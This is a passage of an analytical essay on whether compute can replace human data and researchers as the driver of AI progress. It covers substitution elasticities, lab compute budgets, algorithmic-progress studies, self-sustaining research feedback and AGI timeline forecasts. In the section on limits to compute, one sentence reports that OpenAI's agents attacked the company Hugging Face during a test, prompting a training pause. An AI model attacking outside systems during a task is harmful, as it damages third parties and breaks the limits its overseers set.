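After one doubling of compute, the three outputs differ by less than 10%, so it is hard to infer σ from an early gain. After the tenfold rise, the limiting input depends on σ. At σ = 0.5 it is data, since another 1% of data raises output by 0.91% and another 1% of compute raises it by 0.09%. At σ = 2 it is compute, and the figures are 0.24% for data and 0.76% for compute. The claim is therefore that compute substitutes well for human data, with σ above 1.

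The data loop is the proposed way to substitute compute for data, and earlier experiments give some idea of how much compute this takes. In the Stanford work on pre-training with unlimited compute, roughly 10,000 times the usual compute had the same effect as 3.75 times as much text. Qin and colleagues found that compute replaced data less effectively as models and datasets grew. If so, no single elasticity of substitution (σ) describes the relationship. On problems with a reliable checker, compute produces new solutions more directly, and the amount needed depends on how often the model succeeds. The elasticity is therefore probably much higher in mathematics than in law.

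### The argument from slower data needs

Forecasters who saw compute as central to AI progress argued in 2023 that data was the lesser constraint, because under the Chinchilla rule the need for text grows more slowly than the need for compute. But the need for text can still exceed the supply, because the stock of web text grows even more slowly.

These forecasters also expected developers to use compute to generate almost unlimited data, which assumes that the data loop works. They said that a model trained on general text needs few examples of each new intellectual task because much of what it has learned carries over. They accepted that scarce data on some essential tasks might delay automation of the wider economy.

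They also argued that progress in algorithms seems to depend on hardware. In several fields of computing, including chess programs, software had improved about as fast as hardware. Researchers may need compute to test their ideas, or some ideas may be useful only on powerful machines. Either would explain the similar rates, which would be a strange coincidence if good ideas arrived independently of hardware.

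### How laboratories divide their compute

Companies use most of their research compute for something other than training the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of training each company's released models by its total spending on R&D compute.

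| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. No public figures show how it was divided among these. The publication Transformer mentions guesses that generating data takes around 20% of compute. If that were true of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, the company would have spent about $1 billion on generating data, twice as much as on its final training runs.

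The shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess, and excluding that model's family lowers the company's share to 12.2%. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and chips probably do less computation per dollar in experiments than in final runs because they sit idle between tests and after failures.

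This division suggests that more compute would speed up research even if the data for the final run stayed the same, because researchers could test more ideas. It also suggests that a rival that learns the results can skip many of the experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet models with freely available weights, which many Chinese companies release, trailed the best closed models by only about four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

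That small gap is weak evidence that the leaders could manage with less compute, because followers can copy the leaders' methods instead of discovering their own, and can train on the leaders' output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose.

### Spending on data and compute

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, according to Transformer. Economic theory can turn these figures into elasticities, where an input's elasticity is the percentage gain from 1% more of it. A company that spends its money well shifts it between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's elasticity then equals its share of spending. If such a company spends ten dollars on compute for every dollar on data, 1% more compute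 should bring ten times the gain of 1% more data.

This favours compute, but several things distort the comparison:

- Much of the compute serves customers and contributes nothing to research.
- The spending on outside data leaves out the staff and compute that companies use to produce data themselves.
- No company can buy a second internet, so spending does not reveal how much a doubling of human-written text would help.
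- Some experts, such as the specialists McIntyre's firm needs, are hard to hire at any price, so spending understates what more of them would be worth.

Companies may also misjudge what they need, so their spending may reflect only their beliefs. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what AI laboratories spend on data. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If shares of spending indicate elasticities, the elasticity for research labour would also be substantial, though lower than for compute.

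Changes in spending over time would reveal more about σ. If compute and data are complements, data should take a growing share of spending as compute becomes cheaper. Spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars within two years, but compute budgets have also risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These figures do not show which share is growing.

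### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less compute, so they might seem to make compute less important. In an influential paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced this gain.

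The team, most of them at MIT, reversed the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most reversals changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a network design common in language models before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even including published estimates for innovations the team did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

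The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the size of a typical notable model in 2023. They estimate that, at that size, switching to the Transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and text improved it by a further factor of 3.7. All the other changes they counted added a combined factor of 2.6. The total improvement is a factor of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

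A developer with one-millionth of the compute would have gained only about a factor of 20 from the same discoveries. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Such limits would also make new ideas harder to find, because an idea that works well at large scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test.

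The 88% figure is uncertain. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the researchers had to extend the trends across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also ran no experiments on data. However, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the estimated difference between the designs' scaling trends by 25% in either direction.

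If the finding holds, it supports the argument that data loops make compute the limiting input. It also weakens the strong version of the claim, in which progress accelerates with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson, writing for Forethought, considers a case where algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve his estimate of the number that determines whether AI research accelerates, and he thinks it could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

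### Progress from better data

Other researchers attribute much of the same measured progress to data. The usual estimates measure how much compute a given level of performance takes, and a cleaner dataset lowers that amount just as a better algorithm does. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, says that from 2022 to 2024 the field mostly enlarged models and datasets. He sees more genuine algorithmic progress since then, including the methods that made RL work. But he thinks RL also depended on data, because pre-training had produced models good enough to solve some problems and earn a reward.

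Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a public model design and training method. They trained small models on different combinations of dataset and design, then tested them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model design and training method reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

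The two gains seem to overlap. Patel and Han report that the newest design and dataset together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year. Over six years that is a factor of about 15, far below the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. The credit therefore can't be divided exactly, although the dataset alone produced most of the combined gain.

Patel and Han's results need not conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest gain in the MIT study. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to absorb both mediocre and good text. They think better model designs mattered mainly because they prevented crashes and kept training stable, which made enormous training runs possible.

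Most of the data improvements came from choosing better pages from the same collection of web text, and such gains cannot continue indefinitely. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can take over, and they write that progress from better data would stall if the benefits of synthetic data turned out to be small.

Improving data also takes compute. Developers use it to generate data and to test filters by training many models on differently filtered text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has observed that automated researchers could run these tests. Better data is therefore evidence against compute being the limiting input only when the improvement depends on scarce text, experts or human judgement.

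Recent models show that capabilities can rise without larger training runs. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks improved data is probably a better explanation for such gains than scale-dependent algorithms. However, companies kept building data centres, so the compute available for experiments and data generation continued to grow.

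### Whether researchers can replace compute

Research labour is the other main alternative to compute as the limiting input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied the same kind of production function to research compute and researchers. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

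Their method looks at how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company will use more compute per researcher, and a larger response means that the two are easier to substitute:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of researchers, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. This version gave σ = 2.58, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

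Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it could run on models nearly as large as the company's best. This gave an estimated elasticity of σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

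A made-up example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Then σ is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. Suppose also that the company's best model now takes 100 times as much compute to train. Each full-sized experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher. It has not replaced any experiments with researchers, so σ calculated from full-sized experiments is 0.

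The disagreement is therefore about how large research experiments need to be. Cheaper chips have made research compute abundant if small experiments are enough, but it has only kept pace with model growth if ideas have to be tested at nearly full size.

The data aren't good enough to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The later figures from Denain and Wu suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs in 2024. A different ratio would not affect the estimates if it had stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The staff numbers also include employees who aren't researchers.

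The claim about AGI is strongest if compute easily replaces human data (a high elasticity) but researchers do not easily replace compute (a low elasticity). If researchers and experiments are complements, a company with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run, and compute would limit progress. If they are substitutes, careful thought could replace many experiments.

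With a fixed stock of chips, the same complementarity would make runaway progress unlikely. Whitfill and Wu calculate that runaway progress would then require each advance to make further advances easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) proposes that more efficient algorithms could get around this limit, because each experiment would need less compute and researchers could run more of them on the same chips.

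In Whitfill and Wu's second model, greater efficiency improves what each training run produces but doesn't let researchers test more ideas. Each idea has to be tested on a run as large as those that train the best models, so the number of tests depends only on how many such runs the chips can handle. AI researchers could do better by learning more from small tests, since a test at a thousandth of full size takes a thousandth of the compute. But the scale-dependent gains found by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this would be difficult for some of the most important ideas.

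Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive and suggest that AI companies gather their own. A company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and compute. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice of both. In the equal-weight example, doubling one input raises output by 33% at σ = 0.5 and 46% at σ = 2, so managers would have to distinguish between fairly similar gains. Asking about ten times the compute would make the two cases easier to tell apart.

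As AI systems take on research work, that work becomes another use of compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Theoretical models do not yet cover every use of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the replacement of human researchers by AI but leaves shortages of compute for training and experiments to future work.

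### Limits on compute and its use

If compute limits AI progress, then progress also depends on chip factory capacity and investment. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of chip factory capacity. Fewer than three doublings of AI chip production would fill the factories, after which growth would depend on building new ones. Redwood Research expected training compute to grow more slowly by around 2029, either for this reason or because investors would not pay for more.

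Money already constrains the build-up of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that a faster build-up would require dramatic economic changes. Cunningham and colleagues identify electric power as another constraint. Customers also compete with researchers for chips, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

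Safety requirements can leave available compute unused. OpenAI paused part of the RL training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, and more chips would not have shortened that delay.

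## What the claim implies for AGI timelines

Getting from "compute can make data" to a date takes two more numbers: how much more effective compute AGI needs, and how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the compute in a training run multiplied by gains in efficiency. A run with ten times the compute and an algorithm three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. If growth is steady, the wait is:

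years = ln(increase needed) / ln(growth per year)

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than today's models, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. AGI is then 3.4 years away.

Neither number is firm. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives 10,000 as its best guess for a different gap, the one between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that pre-training becomes three times as efficient each year, which together give 12- to 15-fold annual growth. The result therefore shows how far different assumptions about data would move a date, but it is not a forecast.

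| Assumption | Years to AGI |
|---|---|
| Data never limits progress | 3.4 |
| A shortage of data stops progress for two years | 5.4 |
| Generating data adds a one-time tenfold cost | 4.3 |
| Rising data costs halve the growth rate, in logarithms | 6.8 |
| Each tenfold gain takes 20% less time than the one before | 2.5 |

A data loop that prevented the two-year stop would bring the date forward from 5.4 years away to 3.4. The loop could not bring the date any closer, because ending the data shortage only removes the delay it would have caused.

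A one-time tenfold overhead raises the requirement from 10,000 to 100,000. This adds only 0.85 years, because effective compute grows more than tenfold a year.

Effective compute grows far more slowly if the compute spent on data for each unit of progress keeps rising. If that spending rose 3.9-fold every year, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which is half the growth rate in logarithms. This could happen if developers had to move to harder problems faster than their models improved.

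The shortest AGI timelines depend on accelerating progress, and a data loop accelerates progress only if each round yields a larger gain than the last. No published experiment with repeated rounds has sustained growing gains. A research loop, in which AI systems do AI research, might sustain them, and most arguments about acceleration concern that kind of loop.

The amount of compute AGI requires matters at least as much as any of this. In 2023, Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he also worked through a case with 10³¹. The difference is a factor of 100,000, or 4.3 years of growth at 15-fold a year, so the range of possible dates would still be wide even if every question about data were settled.

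### How forecasting models treat data

Davidson built his model on Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020. As Davidson summarises it, the core of that report has three factors:

- the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, as a range of probabilities that allows for the possibility that no amount would be enough
- the rate at which better algorithms lower that requirement
- the growth of the largest training runs, through better hardware and higher spending

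AGI becomes possible once the largest training run meets the falling requirement. None of the three factors is a supply of data.

Davidson's two main changes were to make progress in hardware and algorithms depend on research spending, which rises as AGI approaches, and to let AI systems do part of the research before AGI arrives. He guessed that by the time AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, it would speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year from then on, and possibly 100-fold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. He put the chance of crossing it within three years at about 50%.

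This framework accounts for data indirectly. Davidson expected AI to automate some tasks well before others, partly because their training data is easier to collect or their answers are easier to verify. Scarce data can therefore widen the gap between automating the first 20% of tasks and the last. But the framework doesn't model a supply of text that could run out.

That omission matters at the growth rates in the illustrative case. Fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about 240 over 3.4 years, and under the Chinchilla rule the amount of training text should grow by the square root of that, about 15-fold. On the historical trend, the largest dataset in 2026 would have about 58 trillion tokens. Fifteen times as much is about 900 trillion, three times Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. A forecast with these numbers therefore depends on developers finding a substitute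 for most of that text.

A more recent model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has a similar gap. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, writes that the model implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, though in practice data could hold progress back more or less than that. A fixed proportion would be roughly right if the same research that improves algorithms also improves generated data. It would be too optimistic if better data kept depending on experts, whose numbers don't grow as algorithms improve.

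Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input, but they leave it out of their numerical estimate because they have no good figures for how strongly capabilities respond to it.

### When feedback becomes self-sustaining

An acceleration is self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of the research loop, the condition is:

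ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

- A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much training compute.
- Ȧ is the speed at which A rises.
- C is the capability of AI systems.
- ε(x, y) is the elasticity of x with respect to y.

The first term covers whether past discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. The second covers the research loop itself. If the total is 1.1, each tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 21% less time than the one before, while at 0.9 each takes about 26% longer.

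To put numbers on the condition, the paper rearranges it into a product of three quantities that must exceed 1:

1. The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. Each has roughly tripled every year, which gives 1.
2. The response of research effort to AI capabilities is the quantity nobody has measured well.
3. The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain, or 15 points for each tenfold gain.

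The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The paper's threshold of a 15% rise in research productivity per index point comes from this figure.

The observed figure of 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

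Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and a calculation by METR (2026) supports a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR assumes that research output is a product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of researchers' time. Multiplying code by M therefore multiplies output by M^β, where β is the share of time spent coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the rest, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be about 7% per point.

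An average over the whole period may also understate the latest gains. The AI Futures Project compares two surveys of Anthropic staff, seven months apart, in which the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold. If the index rose at its usual 15 points a year, the speed-up would have grown by about 14% per point, close to the threshold. But the model in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was more capable than the trend implied, so the index rose by more than this assumes and the true growth per point is lower. The surveys also covered different groups and averaged their answers differently.

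The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold when the whole process of building a model is counted. With the tenfold figure, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. The threshold could also be higher, because measured efficiency includes gains from better training data. If half of the yearly gain, measured in logarithms, came from data and those gains stopped, the return to research would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 31%.

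The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even a thousandfold improvement in that stage would not quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains from AI in work that is easy to verify, where data loops also work best.

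An acceleration would not necessarily lead to AGI, either. The research loop only needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and the paper distinguishes this narrow ability from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI progress in law or management stayed slow for lack of data. This formalizes the doubt about whether gains in mathematics and programming transfer to other work.

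The paper's overall view is that feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. Its authors think that filtering pre-training text brings a one-time boost, while AI may be able to help produce data for later stages of training, including practice environments for RL. In a separate note for METR, two of them write that bottlenecks in data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fade. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

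### Forethought's verdict on pace

Davidson returned to the subject in his September 2026 article for Forethought on data bottlenecks, writing that he would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. The factor of two is his judgement and isn't based on a calculation.

The verdict covers only the second of three phases. In the first, developers scale up current methods until AI matches human researchers at AI research. In the second, AI research accelerates inside data centres. In the third, AI learns thousands of specific jobs. Davidson thinks data problems might significantly delay the first phase, which he has studied less. For the third, he guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

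The length of the first phase could have the largest effect on when AGI arrives. Suppose the first phase takes four years and the second takes one. Doubling the first would delay AGI by four years, while doubling the second would delay it by only one. Davidson's optimism about acceleration is therefore compatible with AGI arriving much later.

In the second phase, he sees no shortage in the quantity of data, because researchers can run many experiments on the same dataset and better algorithms by definition need less compute or data for the same result. He does expect two slowdowns, one from the lack of better-than-human examples and one from the lack of writing about newly invented techniques. Progress would still accelerate if these slowdowns made every step harder in the same proportion.

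That premise can fail, and it fails more easily when the acceleration is weak. If each step would otherwise take 80% as long as the one before, acceleration stops only if the factor by which data problems lengthen a step grows by at least 25% from one step to the next. If each step would otherwise take 95% as long, growth of just over 5% is enough to stop it.

Experiments with data loops give some reason to expect a growing handicap. In R-Zero, majority votes became less reliable as the questions grew harder, and Kotha and colleagues got diminishing gains from rewritten documents. But in both cases the researchers kept the method fixed, whereas Davidson's steps include inventing better methods, which could limit the handicap.

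Other evidence suggests a handicap that stays constant or shrinks. A proof checker is as reliable on a hard theorem as on an easy one. Song and colleagues found that models with more pre-training compute could be better at selecting their own right answers, relative to the room left for improvement. Davidson expects the penalty on new techniques to disappear once AI can learn from as few examples as people do. In his summary, he describes this penalty as about equal for every new paradigm, but in his fuller argument, the penalty eventually ends. Either kind of penalty would allow acceleration to continue.

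An equal handicap is therefore most plausible where programs can check research results, such as whether a new algorithm lowers the compute needed for a test. It is less plausible for choosing research directions, because stronger researchers propose ideas whose flaws are harder to see.

### The case for lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help to improve models but rejects the idea that this will lead to a fast acceleration. Such an acceleration would require a closed loop in which each improvement is larger than the last and nothing is lost. Lambert expects friction, from three main sources, to break these conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in retrospect.

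The first is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss on a test, but that does not always make the model more useful. Leading researchers have to improve many measures at once without making others worse. Lambert recalls the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his own work.

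His second friction is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can run in parallel on n workers, the speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a project's work can be done in parallel, ten agents speed it up 5.3-fold and 100 agents 9.2-fold, but even 10,000 cannot speed it up more than tenfold. The remaining 10%, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next, sets the limit. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, and the same lack of variety weakens data loops.

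Lambert's third friction is competition for resources. People decide which projects receive compute, and he doubts that companies will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone. He considers this a smaller obstacle than the other two.

A reader replied below the essay that better models will create useful synthetic data, especially in mathematics, and that this cancels Lambert's argument about complexity. The reply addresses only part of that argument. A nearly endless supply of checked mathematics could make models better at narrow technical tasks, but Lambert already grants that they will improve at those. The extra data would not speed up experiments that have to run one after another, and it would teach a model to balance many goals only if what the model learns from mathematics transfers to that skill.

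Later evidence bears more directly on Lambert's claim that human intuition will remain the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are promising. The P-Zero tasks had verifiable answers, so they may leave out the decisions Lambert considers hardest.

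"Linear" progress can also be fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index currently rises linearly by about 15 points a year, and each 15 points correspond to roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. A 10,000-fold gap is therefore about 60 points, or four years at the current rate. Lambert thinks that progress in the next few years could produce a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, which many people would call AGI. He argues more against an explosion after that point than for a late date.

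### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

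The group's simplest method extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If data problems stretched the doubling time to seven and a half months, the date would move to spring 2029.

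Halstead's fuller version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All the group's August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from regulation or deliberate pauses. The group makes a separate forecast for AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

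The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a demanding definition of AGI, which requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting contests. The July 2026 figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, came from two questions, each with its own list of tests. The harder list includes assembling a model car and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person.

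| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
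| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

The experts and superforecasters each gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so their unconditional dates would be later still.

Much of the spread comes from differences between the milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The same panels expect strong performance on long programming tasks about 20 years before AGI. These answers are consistent with doubt that skills transfer from checkable tasks to other work, but robust performance in every occupation could also be slow for other reasons.

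Expertise in AI does not guarantee good forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a researcher can succeed by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at predicting the whole field. Forecasters have also changed direction within a year. According to the forum post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only one of the people it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did.

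Their reasons mostly concern measured performance. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first cites a switch to a newer version of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In August the AI Futures Project added coding speed-ups and company revenue as evidence. None of its three forecasters attributed an earlier date to synthetic data, though one LessWrong reader had in 2022. Lifland comes closest to discussing its effect, but he guesses that including data in the model would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if developers find it hard to rely fully on synthetic data.

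Forecasters who extrapolate such trends have little reason to adjust separately for synthetic data, even if it works. Any contribution it has made to recent models is already included in the trends in test scores, coding speed and revenue, so a separate adjustment would count it twice. An adjustment makes sense only if synthetic data is about to become much more or much less useful than it has been.
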